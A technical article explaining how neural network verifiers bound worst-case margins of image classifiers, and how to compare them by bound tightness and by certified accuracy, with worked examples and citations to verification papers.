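# Comparing neural network verifiers: bound tightness on fixed inputs and certified accuracy on benchmark datasets

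## What a verifier computes and the two ways of scoring it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of a network holds for every input in a given region. Researchers most often study robustness, which means that small changes to an input leave the network's answer unchanged. Image classifiers often aren't robust, so an attacker can change the label they give a photograph by altering its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Testing cannot rule out such failures because the region around even one image contains far too many points to try.

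Verifiers differ a good deal in how much they can prove and how long they take, and researchers compare them in two main ways. They measure tightness, which is how close a verifier's bound comes to the true worst case for a single network and input. They also measure certified accuracy by counting the inputs in a test set that the network classifies correctly and on which the verifier can prove it robust.

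Robustness became the standard target partly because it is easy to specify. Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly. But "every image close to this one gets the same label" is a precise statement that a program can try to prove.

### Scores, regions and margins

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. The two datasets that matter most here, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), both have ten classes. Below, f_j(x) is the score of class j, and c is the correct class.

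The region is a box around the original input x₀, which papers call an ℓ∞ ball. Given a perturbation budget ε, it contains every x whose coordinates each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 lets every pixel of an MNIST image move independently by up to a tenth of the full range. The image has 784 pixels, so the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) also cut the box off at 0 and 1, since no valid image has pixels outside that range. A verifier that skips this step has to cover a larger region, which makes the problem harder. The budget also has a natural ceiling of 0.5, because at that size, as Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of the field, an attacker can turn any image into uniform grey.

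The margin at a point x is the score of the correct class minus that of its strongest rival:

m(x) = f_c(x) − max over j ≠ c of f_j(x)

The margin m(x) is positive exactly when the correct class has the highest score. The worst-case margin M is the smallest value of m(x) over the box, and the input is robust if M > 0.

Finding M exactly takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers compute a number L that is guaranteed to be no larger than M. A positive L proves that M is also positive, so the margin is positive at every point of the box and the network misclassifies none of them.

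A positive lower bound on the worst-case margin proves robustness, but a negative one does not disprove it. Suppose the true worst-case margin is 0.8. A verifier that returns 0.3 has proved robustness. A bound of −0.5 is also correct but leaves the question open, because it would be equally valid for an input whose true worst-case margin was −0.2. In practice, verifiers usually bound the difference f_c − f_j for each rival class separately and take the smallest result.

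A verifier is sound if it never reports a false proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance by finding either a proof or a counterexample, which is a point in the box that the network misclassifies. The verifier that returned −0.5 is sound, but it is incomplete if it stops there.

Attacks give upper bounds on M. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a point in the box and repeatedly steps in the direction that most reduces the margin of the correct class, moving the point back into the box whenever a step leaves it. The margin at any point PGD visits is at least M, so an attack and a sound verifier together bound M from both sides. A failed attack doesn't prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues,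 2018) shows an MNIST "eight" for which PGD found no misclassification in 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points at a budget of 0.1. Exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same budget that the network labelled "two".

### Unstable neurons and the cost of an exact answer

Most of the networks in this literature are ReLU networks. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's values, adds constants, and then (except at the output) applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), to each result. A neuron with positive input is active and passes the value on; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single linear function, and one short formula would give the smallest difference between two scores over a box of inputs.

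A toy example from Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, helps show where the difficulty comes from. A small network outputs the larger of its two inputs, using the identity max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂. In the box of half-width 0.1 around (0.9, 0.2), x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.5 and 0.9, so the neuron that computes it is always active and the network is the linear function x₁. In a box of the same size around (0.5, 0.5), the difference ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the network follows one linear function, x₁, in part of the box and another, x₂, in the rest.

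A neuron whose input can take either sign over the region is unstable. A stable neuron is linear over the region and adds almost no work for the verifier, while each unstable neuron doubles the number of cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) notes that a naive solver may have to split a problem with n ReLUs into 2ⁿ subproblems.

Better algorithms do not remove this growth in general. The formal question is whether some input in the region leads to a given kind of output, here a misclassification. Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. NP-complete means that a "yes" is quick to check given a suitable certificate, but no known algorithm answers quickly in every case. A fast one would also solve a very large family of other problems that have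 no known fast algorithm. According to Sälzer and Lange, the hardness persists even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. They attribute it to the ReLUs, because fixing which neurons are active leaves only a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time.

Accepting an approximate answer is not a guaranteed way to avoid the problem either. A verifier's certified radius for an input is the largest budget at which the verifier can prove that input robust. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time verifier is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would.

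All of this concerns the worst case, and verification is easier in practice. Katz and colleagues proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. Soon afterwards, Tjeng and colleagues checked a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units in about 15 seconds per image on average, reaching their time limit on only 0.31% of the images. This was feasible because most of the neurons were stable over such small boxes.

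A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Tjeng and colleagues compared two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each. One averaged 121 unstable neurons per image and took 3.5 seconds to verify, while the other averaged 546 and took 136 seconds. The solver could also rule out more rival classes early in the first network, which will have helped. The difference came from training. The slower network had gone through adversarial training, which adjusts a network to do well on the perturbed images that PGD finds. The faster one had gone through certified training, which lowers a verifier's upper bound on the worst-case loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, describes the same divide in current work, where adversarially trained networks resist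 attacks well but verifiers cannot certify them in reasonable time.

### The families of verifier, from cheap to expensive

The first three families below are convex relaxations, which replace the network's nonlinear steps with a larger convex set that is easier to bound. This set contains all the values the network can produce over the box and some it cannot, so the smallest margin over the set is at most M. These methods are therefore sound but incomplete. For an unstable neuron, let z be its input, h its output, and l and u the lower and upper bounds already computed for z.

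Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation. It keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and passes them from layer to layer. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints μ and half-widths r, the weighted sums have midpoints Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| is W with every sign made positive. IBP then applies ReLU to each end of the interval. Gowal and colleagues estimate that the whole process takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network. The bounds can be loose because IBP ignores how neurons depend on one another. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, although it is always 0, and errors like this build up with depth.

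Linear bound propagation keeps some of that dependence. It encloses each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. The upper line is h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and the lower can be any line through the origin with slope between 0 and 1. Working backwards from a score difference, the verifier substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has one linear function of the input, w·x + b, that lies below the difference everywhere in the box. The minimum of this function over the box, w·x₀ + b − ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|), is the lower bound on the difference. CROWN and DeepPoly are the best-known methods of this type. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng et al., 2018) introduced CROWN and reports a run time of about a minute on one CPU core for a network with over 10,000 neurons. A later version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes of the lower lines by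 gradient ascent to raise the bound.

The linear-programming (LP) relaxation uses the same upper line but keeps two lower ones, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, so that the pair (z, h) lies in a triangle. A solver then finds the smallest margin consistent with all the triangles at once. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) show that this is the best possible relaxation for methods that treat each ReLU separately. A comparison with faster methods is fair only if both start from the same l and u. The LP relaxation runs in polynomial time, but Li and colleagues report that it takes several hours to several days for one input on a typical CIFAR-10 network. Tighter relaxations exist that are semidefinite or treat several neurons jointly.

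Mixed-integer programming replaces the triangle with an exact encoding of the ReLU. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable neuron a variable s that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints: h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·s and h ≤ z − l(1 − s). Setting s = 1 forces h = z, and s = 0 forces h = 0. Allowing s to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle again. The solver searches over the values of these variables, and in the worst case it must check exponentially many combinations.

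Branch and bound runs a similar search using bounds that are quick to compute. The verifier first bounds the margin over the whole region. If the result is inconclusive, it creates two subproblems, either by cutting the box in two or by fixing one unstable neuron as active in the first and inactive in the second, and bounds each again. It continues until it has proved every subproblem, found a counterexample or run out of time. *Closing the Loop* (2026) explains that plain linear bound propagation treats neurons independently, so fixing one may do nothing to tighten the bound. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by attaching an adjustable multiplier to each split, and their method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with an LP solver. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP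 2026)* that its successor, α,β-CROWN, took first place in this year's competition. The tool combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks.

An exact verifier is complete if it has enough time, but with a time limit it behaves like an incomplete one and leaves some instances undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues note.

### The two scores

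Tightness is scored for one network, one input and one budget, which together determine M. The score is how close L comes to M, for instance the gap M − L. Of two sound verifiers, the one with the larger L is tighter on that instance. A verifier that returns −0.5 is therefore tighter than one that returns −2, even though neither certifies the input. When M can't be computed, the margin that PGD finds can be used instead, as an upper bound on M. Some papers instead compare certified radii, found by repeating the proof attempt at different budgets.

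Certified accuracy is a fraction over a test set. For a network f, a verifier V, a budget ε and a time limit T per input, it is

CA(f, V, ε, T) = (number of test inputs that f classifies correctly and V proves robust at ε within T) / (number of test inputs)

All four arguments matter, including the time limit, which is easy to overlook. Ladner and colleagues define an instance as a network, a property and a timeout. An input still undecided at the time limit normally counts as not certified.

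The condition "classifies correctly" is needed because some definitions, including that of Salman and colleagues, measure the margin from whichever class the network predicts at x₀. A verifier can then prove that a wrong prediction is stable, so whoever runs the comparison has to check the label separately. The condition is redundant when the margin is measured from the correct class, since x₀ lies in its own box and a positive worst-case margin therefore implies that the network classifies x₀ correctly.

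| | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Measured on | one network, one input, one budget | one network, a whole test set, one budget |
| Result | a lower bound L, compared with M | a percentage |
| Effect of raising L from −2 to −0.5 | improves | no change |
| Effect of raising L from −0.1 to 0.1 | improves | one more input certified |
| What PGD supplies | an upper bound on M | an upper limit on the percentage |

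For a sound verifier, certified accuracy cannot exceed the true share of robust inputs. That share cannot exceed accuracy under a PGD attack, which cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. For the faster of the two MNIST networks above, at a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy was 98.11% and accuracy under PGD was 95.89%. Tjeng and colleagues' exact verifier decided every image and found that 95.62% were robust. The best earlier certificate, from a relaxation by Kolter and Wong, had reached 94.18%. On a test set of 10,000 images, PGD had therefore missed 27 vulnerable ones, and the older verifier had failed to certify 144 robust ones, so changing only the verifier raised the network's certified accuracy by 1.44 points.

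For the slower network, the certified accuracy also depends on the time limit. With 1,200 seconds of solving time per image, Tjeng and colleagues certified 92.79% of the images and found counterexamples for 4.21%, leaving 3% undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 92.79% and 95.79%, and the certified accuracy is the lower figure.

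## Running a tightness comparison on a fixed network

A tightness comparison keeps the network, inputs and perturbation budget the same and changes only the verifier. It requires choosing what to measure and a reference to measure it against, deciding how each verifier gets its intermediate bounds (the l and u of each hidden neuron), and recording how long each verifier takes. Some of these choices can reverse the verifiers' ranking. A network small enough to bound by hand helps show why.

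### A network to bound by hand

The network has three inputs. With a budget of e, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−e, e], while x₃ stays fixed. There are two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is

m = x₃ − h₁ − h₂

**Exact value.** If x₁ ≥ |x₂|, both neurons pass their inputs on, and h₁ + h₂ = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁, which is at most 2e. Otherwise at most one neuron has a positive output, and that output is at most 2e. The worst-case margin is therefore M = x₃ − 2e, reached at x₁ = e, x₂ = 0.

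**Linear bounds.** The inputs to both neurons range from −2e to 2e. With l = −2e and u = 2e, the upper line h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l) becomes h ≤ z/2 + e. Only the upper lines matter here, because both neurons enter the margin with a minus sign. Substituting them gives

m ≥ x₃ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − e − (x₁ − x₂)/2 − e = x₃ − x₁ − 2e

The x₂ terms cancel, and the minimum is x₃ − 3e, at x₁ = e. α-CROWN cannot improve on this, since it tunes only the lower lines. The LP relaxation also gives x₃ − 3e, because the extra lower line in its triangle has no effect on this margin. Such agreement is common. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) notes that, under mild conditions, backward substitution gives the same bound as an LP solver that has one lower and one upper line per neuron, and takes far less computation.

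**IBP.** Each neuron lies between 0 and 2e, so interval arithmetic gives x₃ − 4e.

IBP loses 2e because it adds two maxima that never occur together. The first neuron reaches 2e only at x₁ = x₂ = e, where the second outputs 0. The linear bounds avoid that error because they preserve each neuron's dependence on x₂, but they replace each ReLU with a straight line. At x₁ = e, x₂ = 0, each neuron outputs e, while the line gives an upper bound of 1.5e.

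Branch and bound closes the gap only after splitting both neurons. Fixing h₁ as active and bounding h₂ by its line still gives a bound of x₃ − 3e, now reached at x₁ = x₂ = e. Once both neurons are fixed, each subproblem is linear and the smallest of the four bounds is x₃ − 2e.

With x₃ = 1, the bounds lead to these decisions:

| Method | Bound | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.4 | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
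| Exact | 1 − 2e | 0.6, proved | 0.4, proved | 0.2, proved | 1/2 |
| Linear bounds, LP | 1 − 3e | 0.4, proved | 0.1, proved | −0.2, undecided | 1/3 |
| IBP | 1 − 4e | 0.2, proved | −0.2, undecided | −0.6, undecided | 1/4 |

Each method proves robustness at every budget below its radius, but not at the radius itself, where its bound is exactly zero. The input is robust at all three budgets. If only the decisions were recorded, the methods would look identical at 0.2, only IBP would fail at 0.3, and only the exact method would succeed at 0.4. The bounds rank the methods in the same order at all three budgets.

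If we delete h₂, the margin becomes x₃ − h₁. The exact worst case is still x₃ − 2e, at x₁ = x₂ = e. The linear bound is x₃ − (x₁ + x₂)/2 − e, whose smallest value is also x₃ − 2e, and IBP gives the same value. All the bounds coincide, so every certified radius is 1/2. This happens because the line touches the ReLU at the corner where h₁ is largest, and there is no second neuron for IBP to combine wrongly. Since only the network changed, the earlier gaps depended on the network as much as on the methods.

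### Fixing the inputs and the budgets

Every method should get the same weights, the same preprocessing and the same list of inputs, chosen before anyone sees the results. Comparisons usually keep only the inputs that the network classifies correctly. Published comparisons often use small samples, from ten images to about a hundred, because exact answers and radius searches require a lot of computation.

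The shape of the input region also affects the comparison. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation (an ℓ₂ ball) instead of the change to each coordinate. In n dimensions, the corners of the smallest box around such a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. α-CROWN builds its bounding lines over boxes of this kind, so it does much worse here than its results on ℓ∞ budgets suggest.

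Comparing bounds at a single budget is rarely enough. In *E-Globe*, Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) took ten MNIST images, computed M exactly by mixed-integer programming, and measured the average distance between M and three lower bounds that take less computation. CROWN-IBP is CROWN with intermediate bounds from IBP.

| Method | Mean gap at 0.01 | Time | Mean gap at 0.1 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
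| CROWN-IBP | 2.57 | 0.0012 s | 68.01 | 0.0029 s |
| CROWN | 0.472 | 0.0014 s | 42.73 | 0.0022 s |
| α-CROWN | 0.467 | 0.096 s | 35.53 | 0.112 s |

At a budget of 0.01, α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes, shrinks CROWN's gap by 1% and takes about 70 times as long. At 0.1, it shrinks the gap by 17% and takes about 50 times as long. Comparing them only at 0.01 would make α-CROWN look pointless. At 0.1, α-CROWN's gap still averages five times the size of the true worst-case margin, so it probably certified few of these images, if any.

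### Choosing the quantity

**The margin bound** is the most direct choice and needs only one run per input, rival class and budget, but scores have no natural unit. Multiplying the last layer of a network by ten leaves every prediction unchanged and makes every gap ten times as large. Gaps are therefore comparable within one network, but averaging them across several is meaningless.

Averaging within a network also needs care. Chiu and colleagues averaged the lower bounds over 20 inputs and all nine rival classes, plotted the average against the perturbation radius, and took the radius where each curve crosses zero as the method's average certified radius. The curves usefully show that the methods start close together and separate as the radius grows, but the crossing point is not an average certified radius. For example, if a verifier's bound is 1 − 10ε on one input and 1 − 2ε on another,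 the certified radii are 0.1 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.3, while the average bound, 1 − 6ε, crosses zero at about 0.17. Averaging over rival classes raises the estimate instead, because an input is certified only when the bound is positive for all nine rivals, and the average can be positive when the lowest bound is not.

**The certified radius** is in the units of the input, so rescaling the scores does not affect it. The usual way to find it is binary search:

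1. Start with a budget of zero as the lower end and a budget that is surely too large as the upper end.
2. Run the verifier at the midpoint.
3. If it finds a proof, move the lower end up to the midpoint. Otherwise move the upper end down.
4. Stop when the ends are closer together than a chosen tolerance, and report the lower end.

Each run halves the interval, so a search over 200 evenly spaced budgets takes about eight runs. A verifier may occasionally fail at one budget, for example because of a timeout, and succeed at a larger one. The search can then miss the largest provable budget, but the radius it returns is still certified.

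Radii are the standard measure for networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid. The mixed-integer encoding of the previous section is exact only for piecewise linear functions like ReLU, so there's usually no exact value to compare with. In *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2022) ran three tools on 20 sigmoid networks and averaged the certified radii over 100 random images for each. VeriNet had the largest average on 13 networks and DeepCert on the other seven. Their averages were 0.0077 and 0.0076 on the smallest MNIST network, and they differed by no more than about 3% on any network.

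A small difference between two tools' averages could reflect large differences on individual images or a small difference on every image. Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue that it reflects large individual differences because averaging reduces the effect of floating-point errors, but that doesn't follow. Reporting the difference for each image would show which is the case, and needs no extra runs because both tools have already run on the same images.

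The NeWise paper's introduction reports improvements of up to 251.28% and 122.22% in certified bounds, but both figures come from the columns for the standard deviation of the radii. On the network behind the 122.22% figure, the average radius rose by about 74%, from 0.0685 to 0.1191. The paper treats a larger spread as a sign that a method is more sensitive to differences between images, which may be right, but spread doesn't measure tightness.

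An average also hides the shape of the distribution, and some researchers now report the radii of all the inputs. Bosman, Berger and colleagues did this for 12 MNIST networks in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. They used the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images, excluding those a network misclassified. They searched for each radius on a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002, using a complete verifier with a limit of one hour per run. For 11 of the 12 networks, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. A few very robust inputs can therefore pull up the mean, so it's worth reporting the median too.

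Because the verifier was complete, these radii depend on the networks and not on the verifier, apart from the effects of the grid and timeouts. An incomplete verifier's radii also depend on the verifier, and the gap between the two sets of radii measures its looseness. The grid step must be smaller than the differences being studied. A step of 0.002 would have hidden the entire difference between VeriNet and DeepCert on the smaller networks.

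Timeouts make the result even less precise. For each input, Bosman and colleagues recorded the largest perturbation budget at which the verifier proved robustness and the smallest at which it found a counterexample. If every run finishes, these two budgets are neighbouring points on the grid. If some runs time out, the gap can be wider, and Bosman and colleagues report the lower budget. This happened for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of network and image on MNIST, but on larger networks for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB (a traffic sign dataset), complete verification required too much computation to give dependable distributions.

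**The area under the certified-robustness curve (CR-AUC)** combines the radii of many inputs into one number. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) plot the share of inputs a method certifies at each budget and take the area under the curve. They can prove that one method is always tighter than the other for only a few pairs of methods, and use the area to compare the rest.

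CR-AUC equals the mean certified radius if a misclassified input counts as a radius of zero, the curve continues until no input is certified, and a method that certifies an input at one budget also certifies it at every smaller one. For example, take three inputs to the worked network with x₃ = 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. Linear bounds certify all three up to e = 0.2, two of them up to 0.4, and one up to 0.6. The area under the curve is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.4, which is also the mean of the three certified radii. The same calculation gives 0.3 for IBP and 0.6 for the exact method.

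On an ordinarily trained convolutional network for MNIST, Jovanović and colleagues found a CR-AUC of 0.73 for IBP, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN. DeepZ uses the same upper line as CROWN and a lower line parallel to it. If the vertical axis is in percent, 3.36 corresponds to a mean radius of 0.0336. They point out that the values depend on the network and its training, so the values can be used to rank methods only when both are fixed. Two methods' curves can also cross, and then the method with the larger area is worse at some budgets, so the curves should be published with the areas.

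**The width of the intermediate intervals** helps show where a method gains or loses tightness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues compared the width, u − l, at each neuron for VeriNet and DeepCert on two networks, one where VeriNet certified the larger radius and one where DeepCert did. On both networks, the tool with the larger radius had mostly narrower intervals, and the difference in width tended to grow from layer to layer.

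How closely the lines fit one neuron is a much poorer guide. In a small sigmoid network that Zhang, Wu and colleagues worked through, lines that minimise the area between themselves and the curve gave a lower bound of −0.079 on the output, which is too low for a proof, while lines that fit the curve less closely gave 0.177, which is high enough. Claims about tightness should therefore be based on the bound at the output.

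### Choosing a reference

The best reference for a margin bound is M itself. Computing M is practical for small networks and small perturbation budgets, but the time required grows quickly. In the comparison by Li, Kazi and colleagues, the mixed-integer solver averaged 161 seconds per image on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, and many of its CIFAR-10 runs hit a limit of 2,500 seconds. A solver that stops at its time limit gives only an interval containing M, and the report should include how often that happened.

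When M cannot be computed, using a PGD margin in its place can make every verifier look looser than it is, because that margin is never below M. In the worked network with x₃ = 1 and e = 0.3, suppose the attack stops early at x₁ = 0.25, x₂ = 0, where the margin is 0.5 instead of the true minimum of 0.4. The linear bound's gap then appears to be 0.4 instead of 0.3, and IBP's appears to be 0.7 instead of 0.6. The difference between the two methods is 0.3 in either case, so a weak attack cannot change their order, but it does distort the ratio of their gaps. IBP's gap is twice as large as the linear bound's but appears to be only 1.75 times as large. Claims such as "closes half of the gap" therefore need the exact value of M or a very good attack.

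On 100 CIFAR-10 images, Li, Kazi and colleagues found that PGD's margins were on average 0.204 above the minimum at a budget of 0.03, and 0.17 above it at 0.01. They also counted PGD as giving an upper bound only when it found a counterexample, so most images had no upper bound from PGD. This is odd, because a failed attack also gives an upper bound.

Their own alternative, E-Globe, represents each ReLU exactly by a pair of non-negative numbers, one of which must be zero, and looks for a local minimum of the margin. Every solution corresponds to a real input, so its margin is a valid upper bound. On the same images, this bound was on average 0.003 above the true minimum at a budget of 0.03, and 0.0005 above it at a budget of 0.01. E-Globe took 1.4 seconds per image on MNIST at a budget of 0.1, so it is a sensible reference when the exact solver is too slow and PGD is too weak.

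Relative gaps, which divide by the size of M, can be misleading. At 0.03, the average relative gap of PGD was 5.78 although the absolute gap was only 0.204, presumably because M was close to zero on some images. Those images are nearest the boundary between robust and not robust, and a mean of relative gaps gives them the most weight even though dividing by M is least stable for them.

For radii, the reference is the exact radius or the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) covers a different kind of certificate, for models that predict a number, but its reporting is a good example to follow. It gives the largest radius searched (5 pixels), the tolerance (0.001 pixels), and the number of inputs that hit the upper limit and were left out of the analysis (18 of 100). Excluding these inputs is defensible, but they are likely to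 be the most robust ones, so the average describes only the rest.

The same paper specifies that it computes the ratio of the reference radius to the certified radius for each input and then averages the ratios, instead of dividing the mean reference radius by the mean certified radius. The two results can differ noticeably. If two inputs have reference radii of 0.1 and 0.5 and certified radii of 0.05 and 0.45, the ratios are 2 and 1.11, with a mean of 1.56, while the ratio of the means is 1.2.

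### Matching the intermediate bounds

In the worked network, every method starts from the same exact range, −2e to 2e, for the inputs of the hidden neurons. In a deeper network, a verifier has to compute these ranges, and any looseness in them carries over into later bounds. If the linear method had received the looser range −3e to 3e, its upper line would be h ≤ z/2 + 1.5e. Its bound on the margin would then fall from x₃ − 3e to x₃ − 4e, which is no better than IBP's, even though the linear method itself is the same.

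This happens with real networks too. In the CR-AUC comparison, Jovanović and colleagues included a version of CROWN that uses IBP for every layer except the last. It scored 2.15, against 3.36 for full CROWN and 3.00 for DeepZ. DeepZ is therefore looser than CROWN if each computes its own intermediate bounds, but tighter than CROWN if CROWN starts from interval bounds. On the ten MNIST images above, CROWN-IBP's gap at a budget of 0.01 was also more than five times CROWN's.

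Extra work at the final layer doesn't fully make up for this. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that branch and bound and cutting planes (extra constraints that tighten a relaxation) refine the problem at that layer but cannot directly and efficiently improve the intermediate bounds. Loose intermediate bounds lead to deeper branching and longer runs.

To compare relaxations, researchers can compute one set of intermediate bounds, give it to every method, and compare only the last step. To compare whole tools, they can let each tool compute its own intermediate bounds, provided they report this. Differences between whole tools can then come from the intermediate bounds as well as the final relaxation, so it would be a mistake to attribute them entirely to the relaxation's shape.

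### Reporting time

A bound is hard to interpret without its running time, since a complete verifier will reach M given enough time. The running time should include computing the intermediate bounds, even if the methods share them. The report should also give the hardware and, for methods such as α-CROWN whose bounds improve as they run, the number of optimisation steps.

A radius search runs the verifier several times per input. With ordinary binary search, Bosman and colleagues needed an average of almost 13 runs per input, more than the theoretical eight, because some runs timed out or ran out of memory. Testing two radii at once cut the average waiting time per input from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised the processor time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. Which version is faster depends on the measure, so the report has to specify whether it uses waiting time or processor time.

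### When a tighter bound carries a chance of error

Everything so far assumes sound verifiers, but some newer methods accept a small chance of error to gain tightness. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduced PT-LiRPA, which estimates the intermediate bounds by sampling. It runs the network on many random points in the region, records the smallest and largest input to each neuron, and widens the range slightly using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how far the true extremes lie beyond those in a sample. It then applies CROWN or a similar method as usual. Marzari and colleagues set the parameters so that the final bound is valid with at least 99% probability.

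A network with two inputs and two hidden layers illustrates the gain. The exact minimum of its output is −33. IBP gives a lower bound of −56, CROWN with interval bounds gives −42, and PT-LiRPA gives −34.9. Most of the improvement comes from one neuron in the second layer. IBP puts its input between −36 and 28, but the true range is −36 to 22. Putting the true range into the same CROWN formulas gives −34.6, with no chance of error, so a deterministic method with good intermediate bounds would have done just as well in this example. In large networks, good deterministic bounds are much harder to get, and sampling takes little compute.

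On real networks, PT-LiRPA certifies much larger radii than CROWN. Averaged over ten images, the certified radius on an MNIST network with two layers of 1,024 neurons rose from 0.0357 with CROWN to 0.0558 with PT-LiRPA. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, it rose by a factor of 3.6, from 0.0024 to 0.0087. The total time for the CIFAR-10 experiment increased from 26 to 82 seconds. Sampling added less than half a second, and Marzari and colleagues attribute the increase to the longer search for a larger radius.

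These radii should not be ranked with CROWN's. A sound verifier's certified radius can never exceed the true radius, so a larger one is always better. A probabilistic radius can be larger because the method is tighter or because the radius is wrong. In the worked network, a sample might put the inputs of both hidden neurons between −1.8e and 1.8e. The upper lines would then fall below the ReLU near the ends of the true range, and the bound would be x₃ − 2.8e. This bound is true because M is x₃ − 2e, but its derivation is invalid. With a range of −0.9e to 0.9e, the same formula gives x₃ − 1.9e, which is false because it exceeds M.

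The 99% applies to a single bound, but a radius search computes many. For the ten images on the two-layer MNIST network, Marzari and colleagues computed intermediate bounds 253 times, or about 25 times per image. If each computation has up to a 1% chance of error, the chance that a reported radius is wrong could be well above 1%. The extreme-value correction also assumes a particular shape for the tail of the sampled values, and ReLU networks meet the conditions for it only after the ReLUs are split into their linear cases.

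PT-LiRPA is still useful. On one MNIST image for which Marzari and colleagues computed the exact range of all ten outputs, its intervals contained every exact range and were narrower than α-CROWN's. They say that probabilistic and provable methods differ in nature and that they do not aim to compare them. A table that includes both should give the confidence level next to each probabilistic result and rank the two groups separately. Running a strong attack at each probabilistic radius is also worthwhile, because a single counterexample inside the radius proves it wrong.

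## What a tightness ranking proves, and where it stops

If someone proves that one verifier's bounds are always at least as tight as another's, the first verifier certifies every input that the second does. A verifier that has only measured tighter in experiments may turn out looser on another network, as has happened with several published results.

### Dominance on a fixed network

For a fixed network, budget and list of inputs, verifier A dominates verifier B if A's lower bound on the margin is at least as large as B's on every input. When B certifies an input, its bound is positive, so A's bound is positive too. A therefore certifies every input that B does, and its certified accuracy is at least as high. If A dominates B at every budget, A's certified radius is also at least as large as B's on every input.

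The usual proof compares the sets over which the two methods minimise the margin, since the minimum over a subset is never lower. The triangle of the LP relaxation lies inside the region between the two lines of linear bound propagation, so the LP bound is always at least as tight when both methods start from the same l and u. This also holds if each method computes its own intermediate bounds, because the triangle over a narrower range lies inside the triangle over a wider one.

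A hybrid-zonotope relaxation dominates IBP for a similar reason. It tracks how neurons depend on one another while they are stable, and gives an unstable neuron the same kind of interval as IBP, from 0 to u, so its range for a neuron is never wider than IBP's.

A method can also dominate another by design. In *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, Tang (2022) describes IBP-Lin, which computes both interval and linear bounds for a neuron and keeps the tighter, so its bounds are never looser than those from IBP alone.

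Few pairs of methods allow such a proof, and for some popular pairs the claim is false. Linear bounds usually beat IBP, as they did on the worked network of the previous section. But consider the margin

m = 0.05 + ReLU(x)

with x₀ = 0.05 and a budget of 0.15, so that x ranges from −0.1 to 0.2. The ReLU is never negative, so M = 0.05 and the input is robust. IBP puts the ReLU between 0 and 0.2 and returns exactly 0.05. CROWN has to replace the ReLU from below with one line, αx, and it picks the slope that leaves the smaller area between the line and the ReLU. That area is αl²/2 + (1 − α)u²/2, which is 0.02 for α = 0 and 0.005 for α = 1. CROWN therefore takes α = 1 and gets m ≥ 0.05 + x, whose minimum is −0.05, so it proves nothing. DeepZ, with a slope of 2/3, also fails. α-CROWN can tune the slope down to 0 and recover the proof.

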